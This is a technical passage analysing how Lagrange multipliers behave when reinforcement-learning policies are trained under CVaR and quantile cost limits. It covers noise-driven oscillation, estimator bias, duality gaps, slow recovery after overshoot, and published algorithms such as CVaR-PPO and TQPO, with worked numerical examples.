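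| | Mean cost | CVaR, same gain | CVaR, gain divided by k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain K_I | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Slope k | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Noise σ | 1.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Cycles without noise | No | Yes, every 14 rounds | No |
| Lasting standard deviation of the constrained quantity | 0.33 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| The same, relative to its true value | 3.3% | 14% | 4.2% |

Most of the damage in the middle column comes from reusing a gain that suited the mean. After the gain is rescaled, the relative fluctuation is 1.27 times that of the mean signal, which is the ratio of the two estimates' relative noise levels (23 and 18 per cent). Exponential costs are a mild case. When harm is rarer and more severe, the relative noise in CVaR is larger and rescaling the gain removes less of the damage.

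A smaller gain allows a larger initial violation. If λ starts one unit too low and friction is weak, the energy argument puts the resulting peak in x at about 1/√K_I. Consistent with this, Stooke and colleagues saw cost swings shrink as they raised K_I. The noise-driven fluctuation, however, grows like √K_I, so when the signal is noisier, the best compromise is a smaller gain and a larger initial violation.

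Noise in the policy gradient adds to the fluctuation. If it contributes a random step of variance s² to x each round, the first balance gains a term s² and the variance becomes (K_I σ² + s²)/(2a). Lowering K_I reduces only the K_I σ² term. The same few tail episodes produce the errors in the gradient and the CVaR estimate, but any correlation between these errors doesn't affect the variance, because it appears in neither balance.

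Many implementations divide the policy objective by 1 + λ, which divides both a and the k in the policy equation by one plus the correct multiplier. The noise-driven variance stays the same because the first balance depends only on the ratio k/a. However, the condition for cycles becomes a² < 4K_I k² × (1 + correct multiplier), so a task that needs a multiplier of 9 starts to cycle at a tenth of the gain needed without the division.

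Real training also moves in discrete rounds, and the order of the steps matters. PPOLag, the PPO-Lagrangian implementation in OmniSafe, updates λ first and then the policy. In the model this order reads

λ_new = λ + K_I(kx + noise), then x_new = (1 − a)x − kλ_new.

Applying the same balance of averages to these two lines gives a standard deviation of 4.8 for the true CVaR, close to the 4.6 from the continuous version. If the policy step uses the old λ instead, the standard deviation is 9.1, so a single round of delay nearly doubles the fluctuation at this gain.

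The model also assumes a plain gradient step on λ, whereas OmniSafe passes the step to a standard neural-network optimiser. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes PPO-Lagrangian with Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and divides the result by their typical size. When noise dominates the signal, this division makes the effective gain roughly η/σ, where η is the optimiser's learning rate. The variance of x is then about ησ/(2a), which is proportional to σ instead of σ². Adam therefore corrects part of the gain mismatch, but its averaging delays the response.

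### Bias moves the resting point

Noise in the CVaR estimate makes the true CVaR fluctuate, and bias in the estimate shifts the level it fluctuates around. If λ stays above zero and has no long-run trend under the plain update, the estimate must equal the limit d on average. Sorted-batch estimates of CVaR are too low on average, so the true CVaR fluctuates around a level above d.

In the exponential example, the estimate from 30 episodes averages 31.62, while the true CVaR is 33.03. Both scale with the mean cost, so the true CVaR is 1.045 times the average estimate at any cost level and settles about 4.5 per cent above the limit. The excess is 13 per cent with ten episodes, 1.4 per cent with 100 and 0.5 per cent with 300. For a limit of 33, the true CVaR would settle at 34.5 with 30 episodes and 37.2 with ten.

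The gain K_I does not appear in this calculation, so neither changing it nor training for more rounds removes the excess. The proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller do not remove it either, because both average to zero once the average signal is zero. The true CVaR also fluctuates. If it is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 34.5 and a standard deviation of 4.6, it exceeds the limit of 33 in slightly over 60 per cent of rounds.

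Lowering d by 4.5 per cent would correct the exponential case but not others. Suppose each episode costs either 250 or nothing, the limit d is 150, and training changes only how often the bad episodes occur. With 30 episodes per round and 6.7 per cent of episodes bad, the probabilities that a batch contains zero, one or two bad episodes are 12.6, 27.0 and 28.0 per cent. The worst three episodes then include 3 − 3(0.126) − 2(0.270) − 0.280 = 1.80 bad ones on average, so the average estimate is 250 × 1.80/3 = 150. Training settles at this point because the average estimate equals the limit, but the true CVaR is 250 × 0.067/0.1, or about 167, which is 11 per cent above the limit.

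### Oscillation in recent training runs

OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares PPOLag with several other algorithms on four tasks, with five random seeds and 10 million steps per run. PPOLag's costs fluctuated strongly and reached larger extremes than those of the alternatives, which OmniSafe attributes to the difficulty of choosing a good starting value and learning rate for λ. An implementation of the PID-controlled multiplier markedly reduced the extremes. The comparison measures oscillation by the largest violations and by how often costs stay below the limit, after removing points more than three standard deviations out. These measures reflect how widely costs spread, but not whether they rise and fall in regular cycles. The multiplier updates used the mean episode cost, as OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* page specifies.

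In *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dai, Ji and colleagues instead attributed the oscillation to delay. They argued that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so the penalty is too weak at first and too strong later. To compensate, they added a quadratic penalty on violations. They tested this method on eight tasks with an expected-cost constraint, and in four of them the plain Lagrangian baseline had a narrower confidence interval on final cost. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, the costs were 22.2 ± 5.3 for the baseline and 24.3 ± 19.7 for the new method. These intervals may mostly reflect differences between runs, so they are weak evidence about oscillation within a run.

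Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same diagnosis for a harder setting. They constrain the cost from every state separately, so a neural network has to supply a multiplier for each state. Raising the multiplier for one state tends to raise it for similar states, which spreads any overshoot. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, the single-multiplier and plain network baselines both oscillated strongly. Their method, ALaM, combines a quadratic penalty with a new training method that fits the network to a calculated target value instead of updating its weights directly along the violation signal. It was more stable and had the best overall balance of return and cost.

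Zhang and colleagues then kept the quadratic penalty but went back to updating the network directly. Training became less stable again, so delay in λ was not the only cause of instability in their setting. The signal was the expected future cost predicted by learned critics, with a tolerance of 0.1, so the experiment involved no CVaR estimate.

In the linear model, a quadratic penalty of strength c adds friction by changing the first equation to dx/dt = −(a + ck²)x − kλ. A lagging multiplier and weak friction are therefore two descriptions of the same mechanism behind the oscillation. A proportional term in the update of λ also adds friction.

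*PPO-EAL* (2026), a paper on safe robot control, instead attributes the oscillation to the max operator in its objective, which makes the penalty change abruptly at the limit. It adds a correction based on the rate of change of the cost. The abrupt change may well make the swings worse, but the linear model oscillates without a max operator, so removing the operator would not be enough. This paper, too, constrains expected cost.

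A few algorithms apply the plain update to a tail estimate. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) computes the empirical CVaR over a sliding window of recent episode costs and uses it in this update instead of its critic's estimate, so that critic errors cannot distort λ. The window holds more episodes than a single round provides, which lowers both noise and bias, but some of them come from earlier policies, so the estimate lags behind the current policy.

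## Learning the threshold, the policy and the multiplier together

An algorithm can learn the threshold ν by gradient descent alongside the policy and λ, instead of sorting episodes every round. The three then depend on one another, and an inaccurate ν makes the signal used to update λ inaccurate.

### The updates in CVaR-PPO

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) designed CVaR-PPO to make policies robust, in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*. They prove that the loss of return under altered physics or disturbed observations has a bound that grows with the gap in expected return between the best and worst states. As a practical substitute for that gap, they control the tail of the return. The algorithm therefore has no separate cost, and it requires the mean return of the worst share α of episodes to stay above a set value. If C is the negative of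 the return, this is the familiar constraint CVaR(C) ≤ d.

1. The current policy generates N episodes.
2. The threshold moves by ν ← ν − K_ν λ (1 − s/α), where s is the share of episodes with C ≥ ν. It rises when more than a share α of episodes lie at or above it and falls when fewer do.
3. The policy takes a gradient step that raises PPO's reward objective and lowers (λ/α) × the average of max(C − ν, 0).
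4. The multiplier moves by λ ← λ + K_I (ν + average of max(C − ν, 0)/α − d). This is the plain update, with the Rockafellar–Uryasev total at the current ν as its estimate.
5. The critic updates its predictions of the return.
6. The algorithm replaces d with the mean cost of the worst K of the N episodes, for use in the next round.

In step 3, the reward term uses a separate advantage for each action, but the tail term gives every action in an episode the same weight, (λ/α) max(C − ν, 0). With λ = 1, α = 0.1 and ν = 23, an episode with a cost of 43 gets a weight of 200, and an episode with a cost of 22 gets a weight of 0. PPO's clipping applies only to the reward term, so it does not limit how much one extreme episode can change the policy.

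The pseudocode seems to contain two misprints, since it moves the policy against the gradient of the reward objective and the critic towards larger errors. The main text gives the policy gradient the right sign. The λ update in the pseudocode also lacks a floor at zero, although the problem statement requires λ ≥ 0. Without it, λ could become negative, and the policy step would then reward tail cost.

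### A limit that moves with the policy

Ying and colleagues reset d because they consider a fixed limit unreasonable while the policy is still improving. They choose K/N larger than α, so the limit is an estimate of CVaR at a wider tail fraction. CVaR at this wider fraction is lower than CVaR at α unless the worst episodes all have the same cost.

For exponential costs with mean 10, CVaR is 33.0 at a tail fraction of α = 0.1 and 26.1 at a tail fraction of 0.2. If K/N is 0.2, the policy stays the same and the estimates are exact, the average signal is the difference, 6.9. At K_I = 0.02, λ then gains 0.14 per round, or 14 in 100 rounds. Halving every cost only halves the signal. The signal averages zero or less only while the tail improves from one round to the next by at least the gap between the two CVaRs.

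Under this rule, λ rises whenever tail improvement is slow, and it may not settle. This may be a sensible way to raise the worst returns, but it does not test whether λ can hold a tail cost at a limit the designer sets.

### Results on simulated robots

Ying and colleagues compared CVaR-PPO with four other algorithms on five walking, running and swimming tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained ten policies with each algorithm on each task. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation for three of the algorithms. The last column shows the gap between CVaR-PPO and PPO divided by its standard error, calculated from the published figures.

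| Task | CVaR-PPO | PPO | Earlier CVaR policy gradient | Gap to PPO in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,515 ± 247 | 3,372 ± 301 | 7 ± 4 | 1.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,681 ± 1,121 | 3,245 ± 947 | 929 ± 563 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 3,194 ± 648 | 2,946 ± 944 | 597 ± 220 | 0.7 |
| Swimmer | 183 ± 46 | 122 ± 8 | 55 ± 19 | 4.1 |
| Hopper | 3,145 ± 158 | 2,726 ± 886 | 1,039 ± 21 | 1.5 |

CVaR-PPO had the highest mean return on every task, but only the Swimmer gap is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. The fourth column shows an early version of Chow and colleagues' algorithm, which Ying and colleagues implemented with a neural network. Its returns are close to those of the unconstrained basic policy gradient, for example 929 against 897 on HalfCheetah, so its low returns are probably due mostly to the weaker optimiser.

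In further tests, Ying and colleagues changed the robots' mass and added Gaussian noise to the observations. CVaR-PPO kept a clear advantage on Swimmer and Hopper, which is evidence that a tail penalty can help the return. However, the main text does not show how λ changed during training or compare the tail return with its limit, so it is unclear whether λ oscillated or whether the constraint held.

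### What a stale threshold does to λ

The ν update is scaled by λ because ν appears in the Lagrangian only in the term that λ multiplies. Therefore ν moves slowly when λ is small and not at all when λ is zero. The policy keeps changing in the meantime, so ν can become badly out of date.

A stale ν raises the estimate on average, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev total H(ν) is never below the true CVaR. Suppose costs are exponential with mean 10, ν sits at the correct 23.0 and λ has dropped to zero. Without a penalty, the policy becomes riskier until the mean cost is 20. The true CVaR is now 66.1, but the average estimate is

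23.0 + 20 × e^(−23.0/20)/0.1 = 23.0 + 63.2 = 86.3.

With d = 40, the average signal is 46.3 instead of 26.1, so λ starts to rise almost twice as fast as it would with a correct threshold. More generally, if the true CVaR is above d, then H(ν) is also above d, and the average signal is positive at any ν. A frozen threshold therefore cannot, on average, hold λ at zero while the tail constraint is violated. Single batches can still miss the tail, which is a separate cause of multiplier collapse.

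The same property causes trouble when the policy improves. Suppose ν is 46.1, the correct value for a mean cost of 20, and the mean cost then falls back to 10. The true CVaR is now 33.0, within the limit of 40, but the estimate averages 46.1 + 1.0 = 47.1, so the multiplier keeps rising. Because the excess above ν is never negative, the estimate can't fall below ν, and every signal is positive as long as ν is above d.

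The threshold also falls more slowly than it rises. At α = 0.1, it can drop by at most K_ν λ per round, when no episode reaches ν, and rise by at most 9K_ν λ, when all of them do. In the example, with K_ν = 1 and λ constant at 1, the average movement takes ν from 46.1 to 25 in about 37 rounds. At λ = 0.1, it takes about 370.

Removing the factor λ from the update of the threshold ν would let ν track the policy at any λ. This would not change where ν settles, since λ only scales the gradient.

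### Step sizes and the convergence proof

Chow and colleagues use the same three updates, including the factor λ, but add projections and conditions on the step sizes, which shrink over the rounds k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the updates can cover any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the total effect of noise stays bounded. The step size for λ must also become negligible relative to the policy's, and the policy's relative to ν's.

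Step sizes of k^(−0.6) for ν, k^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/k for λ meet these conditions. After 10,000 rounds they are 0.0040, 0.00063 and 0.0001, so ν moves about 40 times as fast as λ when their gradients are equal in size.

This separation lets the proof treat one quantity at a time. For a fixed policy and λ, the Lagrangian is convex in ν, and ν converges to a minimiser. The policy then changes as if ν were always at its minimiser for the current policy, and settles at a local optimum for the current λ. Finally, λ changes as if the policy and ν had already settled. Chow and colleagues conclude that the three quantities reach a local saddle point, where no small change to ν or the policy lowers the Lagrangian and no change to λ raises it. The policy at such a point is locally optimal and meets the CVaR limit, provided λ has stayed below its cap.

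The proof does not need large batches because, for a given ν, each update is an unbiased average over independent episodes, and the shrinking step sizes remove the noise over time. Practical algorithms usually keep their step sizes constant, which violates the condition that their squares have a finite sum, so λ keeps fluctuating with the noise. Ying and colleagues give CVaR-PPO separate learning rates for ν, the policy and λ but do not specify how the rates should rank by size.

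Chow and colleagues tested the method on a purchasing problem, in which a buyer decides whether to accept the current price or wait. The tail fraction was 0.05 and the CVaR limit was 3. The policy-gradient version had a CVaR of 2.00 and a mean cost of 2.00, and two actor-critic versions had CVaRs of 2.15 and 2.21 and mean costs of about 1.33. Without a constraint, the policy gradient had a CVaR of 4.46 and a mean cost of 1.18.

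All three constrained policies therefore stayed well within the limit but had a higher mean cost. Noise is an unlikely reason for the policy-gradient result, because the run used 500,000 trajectories, which gives 25,000 tail episodes. Chow and colleagues attribute the result to local optima. By their theorem, λ must be zero at a local saddle point where the constraint has slack, so if the policy had fully converged, no small change could lower its mean cost, although policies with a much lower mean cost existed. In their second test, on choosing advertisements, the tail mean of the number of clicks had to be at least 0.12. The constrained policies reached 0.126 and 0.137, so the method can also end close to its limit.

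### The Q-learning version

Borkar and Jain (2014) proposed a related algorithm for problems small enough to store action values in a table. Cheng's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), restates the algorithm and examines how it behaves before it converges. The algorithm's state includes the cost accumulated so far in the episode, because the best action under a CVaR limit can depend on that cost.

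Borkar and Jain also use three speeds, but in a different order. The action values, and with them the policy, change fastest, followed by ν and then λ. In Cheng's restatement, the ν update is not multiplied by λ, so the threshold keeps adapting when λ is zero. Borkar and Jain prove convergence to the set of saddle points in the limit, but the theorem does not cover behaviour after a finite number of episodes.

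Cheng identifies a weakness in that early phase. The algorithm learns a table of tail costs and uses its value at the initial state as the estimate for updating λ. Once Cheng has corrected an inconsistency in the table's update rule, that value equals the average of C over all episodes, with C counted as zero unless it exceeds ν, divided by α. This equals CVaR only when C exceeds ν in exactly a share α of episodes. Cheng shows that an error in the estimated tail probability is multiplied by ν/α in the estimate used to update λ.

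With exponential costs of mean 10 and α = 0.1, the effect is large compared with that of the Rockafellar–Uryasev total:

| Threshold ν | Share of episodes above ν | Tail-cost average | Rockafellar–Uryasev total | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.2 | 12% | 37.4 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| 23.0 | 10% | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 25.3 | 8% | 28.2 | 33.3 | 33.0 |

If the threshold is 10 per cent too high, the tail-cost average is 15 per cent too low, and λ could fall while the constraint is still violated. The same error barely changes the Rockafellar–Uryasev total.

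To fix this, Cheng computes the signal from a rolling buffer of up to 8,000 recent episode costs with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and uses the table only to choose actions. On a simulated taxi-dispatch task with α = 0.1, this version passed a set of feasibility and optimality checks with one and two taxis. With three taxis under a shared limit, it stalled on all five seeds. Cheng attributes this to the size of the joint table and the variance of the taxis' combined cost. Cheng does not prove that the modified algorithm converges.

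### Does a right multiplier exist?

All of these algorithms look for a λ at which the best policy also meets the limit. For a tail constraint, such a λ may not exist, even when the estimates are exact.

Suppose that at the start of each episode a policy chooses at random between a safe mode, with reward 0 and cost 0, and a risky mode, with reward 10 and cost 100. It chooses the risky mode with probability p. Let α = 0.1 and d = 50. The mean return is 10p. The worst tenth of episodes contains a share p/0.1 of risky ones as long as p is at most 0.1, and only risky ones above that, so

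CVaR = 1000p for p ≤ 0.1, and CVaR = 100 for p ≥ 0.1.

The limit of 50 allows p up to 0.05, which gives a return of 0.5. The Lagrangian is 10p − λ(CVaR − 50), and its values at four choices of p are:

| p | Return | CVaR | Lagrangian at λ = 0.01 | Lagrangian at λ = 0.1 | Lagrangian at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | −4 | −9 |
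| 1 | 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 5 | 0 |

The Lagrangian is 50λ at p = 0, 10 − 50λ at p = 1, and 0.5 at p = 0.05 for every λ. As a function of p, it consists of two straight pieces whose slope increases at p = 0.1, so its maximum is always at p = 0 or p = 1. The best p jumps from 1 to 0 as λ rises past 0.1, and no λ makes p = 0.05 the best choice. The maximum is smallest at λ = 0.1, where it equals 5. The best permitted return is 0.5, so the duality gap is 4.5.

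The convergence proof of Chow and colleagues avoids this difficulty by taking the optimal policy to vary continuously with λ, which fails here. Their result is also local, and a local saddle point does exist at p = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, where the Lagrangian is flat for p between 0 and 0.1. Training can easily leave that region, however. Let p change at the rate K_p (10 − 1000λ) and λ at the rate K_I (1000p − 50). The quantity

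K_I (p − 0.05)² + K_p (λ − 0.01)²

then stays constant, because its two parts change by equal and opposite amounts. The swings never shrink, as Platt and Barr's analysis predicts for a problem without curvature. If training starts at p = 0.05 with λ = 0, p peaks at 0.05 + 0.01√(K_p/K_I), which exceeds 0.1 whenever K_I is less than a twenty-fifth of K_p. The convergence proofs ask for a λ that is much slower than the policy, and in this example that is what lets p escape.

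Once p is above 0.1, CVaR stays at 100 and its gradient with respect to p is zero. The reward then pushes p to 1 regardless of λ, which increases every round without effect. Chow and colleagues raise the cap on λ when λ reaches it, but no cap is high enough here.

The gradient is exactly zero because the risky mode's cost is fixed at 100. If that cost were instead uniformly distributed between 90 and 110, CVaR above p = 0.1 would be 110 − 1/p, with a slope of 1/p². Starting from p = 1, p would begin to fall only once λ exceeded 10, a thousand times its value of 0.01 at the local saddle point. The λ needed to keep reducing p shrinks as p falls, so p would then drop all the way to 0, and by that point λ would be far too high.

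### Fixing the threshold

For a fixed ν between 0 and 100, the estimate in the original two-mode example is

H(ν) = ν + p(100 − ν)/0.1 = ν + 10p(100 − ν),

which is linear in p over the whole range from 0 to 1. At ν = 0 it is 1000p, so the Lagrangian is 10p − λ(1000p − 50). At λ = 0.01 this equals 0.5 for every p, the same as the best permitted return, and the duality gap disappears. The penalty also works above p = 0.1, where any λ over 0.01 pushes p down.

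The value of ν matters. The best p for a given ν makes H(ν) equal to 50, and the matching λ is 1/(100 − ν):

| Fixed ν | Best p | Return | Correct λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.0375 | 0.375 | 0.0125 |
| 40 | 0.0167 | 0.167 | 0.0167 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Every row meets the CVaR limit because H(ν) is never below CVaR, but only ν = 0 allows the full return. This threshold is right here because 95 per cent of episodes have zero cost at the optimum. When ordinary episodes also have some cost, ν = 0 is too strict, because it limits the mean cost to αd.

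The problem returns when the algorithm learns ν. If more than a tenth of episodes are risky, ν moves towards 100, and the factor (100 − ν) in the policy's penalty shrinks to zero. The faster ν adapts, the sooner the penalty disappears. Updating the policy faster than ν, as Borkar and Jain's algorithm does, may therefore be safer in this example than the order Chow and colleagues use, because the policy then faces a nearly fixed threshold.

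A limit on mean cost never creates such a gap if policies can be mixed by picking one at random at the start of each episode. The mixture's mean return and mean cost are weighted averages of those of the policies in it. The best return at a given mean cost, F(c), is therefore concave, and if some policy has a mean cost strictly below the limit, a slope of F at the limit gives a correct λ. CVaR does not average in this way. In the example of easy and hard starting layouts, an even mixture of the safe and risky modes has a CVaR of 100, twice the average of their CVaRs.

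### Two-level methods

Two recent approaches use the fact that the gap disappears once ν is fixed. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) covers a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, each of which has an auxiliary variable like ν. For fixed values of these variables, the problem is an ordinary constrained one with no duality gap under suitable conditions. The algorithm searches over the variables in an outer loop and runs a standard solver such as PPO in the inner loop. The duality result holds for a given ν, which is consistent with the two-mode example, where the gap arises because the inner problem optimises ν and the policy together for each λ. The method also measures risk over the rewards of individual steps instead of whole episodes, so its constraint differs from a limit on the CVaR of episode cost.

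*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) keeps the risk measure on the total over an episode. Its method, SRCPO, handles spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail fractions. An outer problem chooses the threshold variables, and an inner problem finds the best policy for them. In the two-mode example, the inner problem would produce one row of the last table, and the outer problem would pick the row with ν = 0. Kim and colleagues prove convergence to an optimal policy for problems with finitely many states and actions, a stronger guarantee than the local one of Chow and colleagues. The proof does not cover continuous control tasks, but they report that SRCPO had the best return on these tasks among the risk-constrained algorithms that met their limits.

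The outer search requires extra computation because the algorithm has to evaluate more than one threshold. At a fixed ν, the constraint signal is still noisy, but it doesn't have the downward bias that sorting introduces. An algorithm that enforces the inner constraint with a multiplier can still oscillate. At ν = 0 and λ = 0.01, the two-mode Lagrangian is flat in p, so setting λ correctly is not enough to bring the policy to p = 0.05.

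## Overshoot and slow recovery

The linear model of oscillation treats rises and falls of λ alike, which is reasonable near the solution but not early in training. Because episode costs are nonnegative, the plain update can lower λ by at most K_I × d per round, while an unsafe policy can raise it by many times that amount.

### Five rounds to undo one

Suppose the cost limit d is 15, the integral gain K_I is 0.02, and the untrained policy has a tail cost of 90. The signal is 90 − 15 = 75, so λ rises by 1.5 per round. If the tail cost stays at 90 for ten rounds, λ rises by 15. The lowest possible signal is −15, when the tail cost is zero, and it lowers λ by only 0.3 per round. Reversing the increase therefore takes at least 50 rounds.

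Recovery takes as few as five rounds per bad round only if all of the worst episodes cost nothing. If the over-cautious policy has a tail cost of 10, the signal is −5 and undoing the ten bad rounds takes 150 rounds. Dividing the policy objective by 1 + λ delays recovery further, because the weight on cost drops only from 0.94 to 0.75 as λ falls from 15 to 3, which takes at least 40 rounds.

Mean cost has the same floor, but using CVaR makes the asymmetry worse if the limit stays the same. With exponential costs, a CVaR of 90 at α = 0.1 corresponds to a mean of 27. At a limit of d = 15, the mean signal is then 12, which a single round at zero cost would undo. Raising the limit in proportion removes this difference between the two signals, but not the effect of outliers. If one of 30 episodes has an extra cost of 500, the mean rises by 17 and the CVaR estimate, which averages the worst three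 episodes, rises by 167. At d = 15, recovering from that episode takes at least 11 rounds with CVaR and just over one with the mean.

### Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization

*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) identifies this asymmetry as the reason λ overshoots early and recovers slowly. Its algorithm, Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO), builds on PPO and constrains the value-at-risk rather than CVaR, so the signal is ν − d. Each round has three steps.

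1. The algorithm finds the value-at-risk of the batch and moves a running estimate ν part of the way towards it.
2. The policy takes a PPO step on its reward with a penalty of λ that depends on which side of ν the episode's cost falls. The exact gradient of a quantile also contains the probability density of cost at ν. Li and colleagues leave this out because it is hard to estimate and always positive, so it affects only the length of the step.
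3. λ moves by the signal times a rate, which differs for rises and falls.

The published formula for step 2 subtracts λ from episodes at or below ν, which would favour costly episodes. The derivation appears to contain a sign error, and the penalty should apply to episodes above ν.

Let p be the estimated probability that the quantile estimate is below d, and δ a small constant. The rates in step 3 are

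rise rate = (p + δ)/(1 + δ), fall rate = (1 − p + δ)/(1 + δ).

Early in training almost every estimate is above d, so p is close to 0. With δ = 0.1, the rise rate is 0.09 and the fall rate is 1, a ratio of 11. Li and colleagues round these rates to 0.1 and 0.9. In the example with d = 15, an unsafe round now raises λ by 6.8, and a round with zero cost lowers it by 15.

This advantage lasts longer when p covers more history. If p covers only the last few rounds, a run of cautious rounds pushes it towards 1, and the rates swap. λ then falls at a rate of 0.09, just when a fast fall would help most. With a longer history, p stays low for a while and λ can come back down.

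Li and colleagues' proof that TQPO converges requires the step sizes for λ to shrink towards zero. The tilted rates never fall below δ/(1 + δ), so the proof does not cover them unless they are also multiplied by a shrinking factor.

### Three tasks and an ablation

Li and colleagues ran five seeds per setting on three simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot has to reach goals without touching obstacles. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. The next goal is predictable in SimpleEnv and appears at random in DynamicEnv, while GremlinEnv adds moving obstacles. The cost limit was 15, and 90 or 95 per cent of episodes had to stay within it (α = 0.1 or 0.05). PPO-Lagrangian kept its mean cost near 15, but fewer than 70 per cent of its episodes were within the limit.

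The main comparison was with the quantile-constrained algorithm of Jung and colleagues, which fits a Weibull tail to a learned cost distribution.

| Task | Required safety | Return, Jung and colleagues | Safety, Jung and colleagues | Return, TQPO | Safety, TQPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv | 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| SimpleEnv | 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
| DynamicEnv | 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
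| DynamicEnv | 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
| GremlinEnv | 90% | 0.33 | 92% | 0.77 | 90% |
| GremlinEnv | 95% | −1.43 | 94% | −0.66 | 93% |

TQPO had the higher return in every row, but in three of the six it fell one or two points short of the required safety level. That shortfall is about the size of the variation between seeds, so the claim that TQPO fully meets the constraints is slightly overstated.

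These results do not separate the effect of the tilt from that of the new quantile gradient, but an ablation at the 95 per cent level does. It compares TQPO with equal rates, with fixed rates of 0.2 for rises and 0.8 for falls, and with the adaptive rates.

| TQPO version | SimpleEnv return | SimpleEnv safety | DynamicEnv return | DynamicEnv safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 10.3 ± 0.3 | 96% ± 1 | 5.3 ± 0.2 | 95% ± 1 |
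| Fixed tilt | 13.9 ± 0.8 | 92% ± 2 | 11.9 ± 0.2 | 92% ± 1 |
| Adaptive tilt | 14.2 ± 0.3 | 95% ± 1 | 12.5 ± 0.2 | 94% ± 1 |

The adaptive tilt accounts for about four fifths of TQPO's advantage over the older algorithm on DynamicEnv and about a third on SimpleEnv. All versions trained for a fixed time, so part of the gain may be faster recovery that the untilted version would have matched with longer training.

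None of these runs constrained CVaR, but the diagnosis still applies because it requires only that cost cannot be negative. CVaR makes the problem worse. For the same policy, CVaR is never below the value-at-risk, so early signals are at least as large. CVaR is also harder to bring to zero. If one episode in 20 costs 60 and the rest cost nothing, the value-at-risk at α = 0.1 is 0, and with d = 15, λ falls at its maximum speed. The CVaR is 30, so λ would still be rising. It is less clear whether the remedy applies, because unequal rates are sensitive to noise.

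### Unequal rates turn noise into bias

Suppose a policy is exactly at the limit, and each estimate is either 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. Under the plain update these errors cancel. With rates of 0.2 and 0.8, λ rises by 2 half the time and falls by 8 the other half, so it drifts down and the policy becomes riskier. If the average estimate is x above d, the drift stops when

0.2 × (10 + x) = 0.8 × (10 − x), which gives x = 6.

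If the errors were 20, x would be 12, so the bias grows in proportion to the noise. For normally distributed errors, the updates balance when the average estimate is 0.55 standard deviations above the limit d. At that point the average excess over d is four times the average shortfall, which offsets the multiplier falling four times as fast as it rises.

This matches the ablation, in which the fixed tilt gave 92 per cent safety on both tasks against a target of 95. Li and colleagues attribute that result to λ falling too low later in training. If episode costs were exponential, a policy with 8 per cent of episodes above 15 would have a value-at-risk of 17.8 at α = 0.05, or 19 per cent over the limit. Sorting roughly 25 episodes gives errors of about 30 per cent in the quantile estimate, which would produce that excess. TQPO smooths its estimate, which reduces sampling error, so some of the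 excess would have to come from real swings in the policy's cost, which bias λ in the same way as sampling error.

CVaR estimates would shift the resting point further. The next table shows how far the true value exceeds the limit for exponential costs and α = 0.1, assuming that λ changes slowly and that sampling is the only source of noise.

| Episodes per round | Mean cost, fixed tilt | CVaR, plain update | CVaR, fixed tilt |
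|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 13% | 41% |
| 30 | 11% | 4.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 6% | 1.4% | 9% |

The low bias of sorted estimates accounts for the whole excess under the plain update, and the fixed tilt adds the rest.

The adaptive tilt mostly avoids this. When half the estimates are on each side of d, p is 0.5 and the two rates are equal, so symmetric noise causes no bias. For small δ, the adaptive rule settles where the average miss above d equals the average miss below it. CVaR estimates are skewed, so at that point the average estimate is below d, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the exponential example with 30 episodes. This offsets most of the sorting bias. With δ = 0.1, the true CVaR settles about 1 per cent above the limit instead of 4.5 per cent. The match is a coincidence of this example, since the rule does not measure the sorting bias.

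If an update rule treats large and small signals differently, the value where λ settles depends on the noise. Let λ change by f(signal), and let the signal be a with probability b/(a + b) and −b with probability a/(a + b), where a and b are positive, so that its average is zero. λ does not change on average only if b f(a) + a f(−b) = 0, which means f(a)/a = f(−b)/(−b). For this to hold for every a and b, f must be a constant times the signal, which is the plain update. Designers must therefore choose between slow recovery and a settling value that depends on the noise, unless the rule returns to the plain update once training has settled.

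Some constrained-optimisation methods update the multiplier only on positive signals. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* that such a multiplier cannot fall once the constraint holds. Signed signals let it fall, but they also add each batch's noise to its stored value. They instead compute a target, max(0, λ + ρ × signal), where ρ is a positive scale. The policy uses the target as its penalty weight, and the stored λ moves part of the way towards it.

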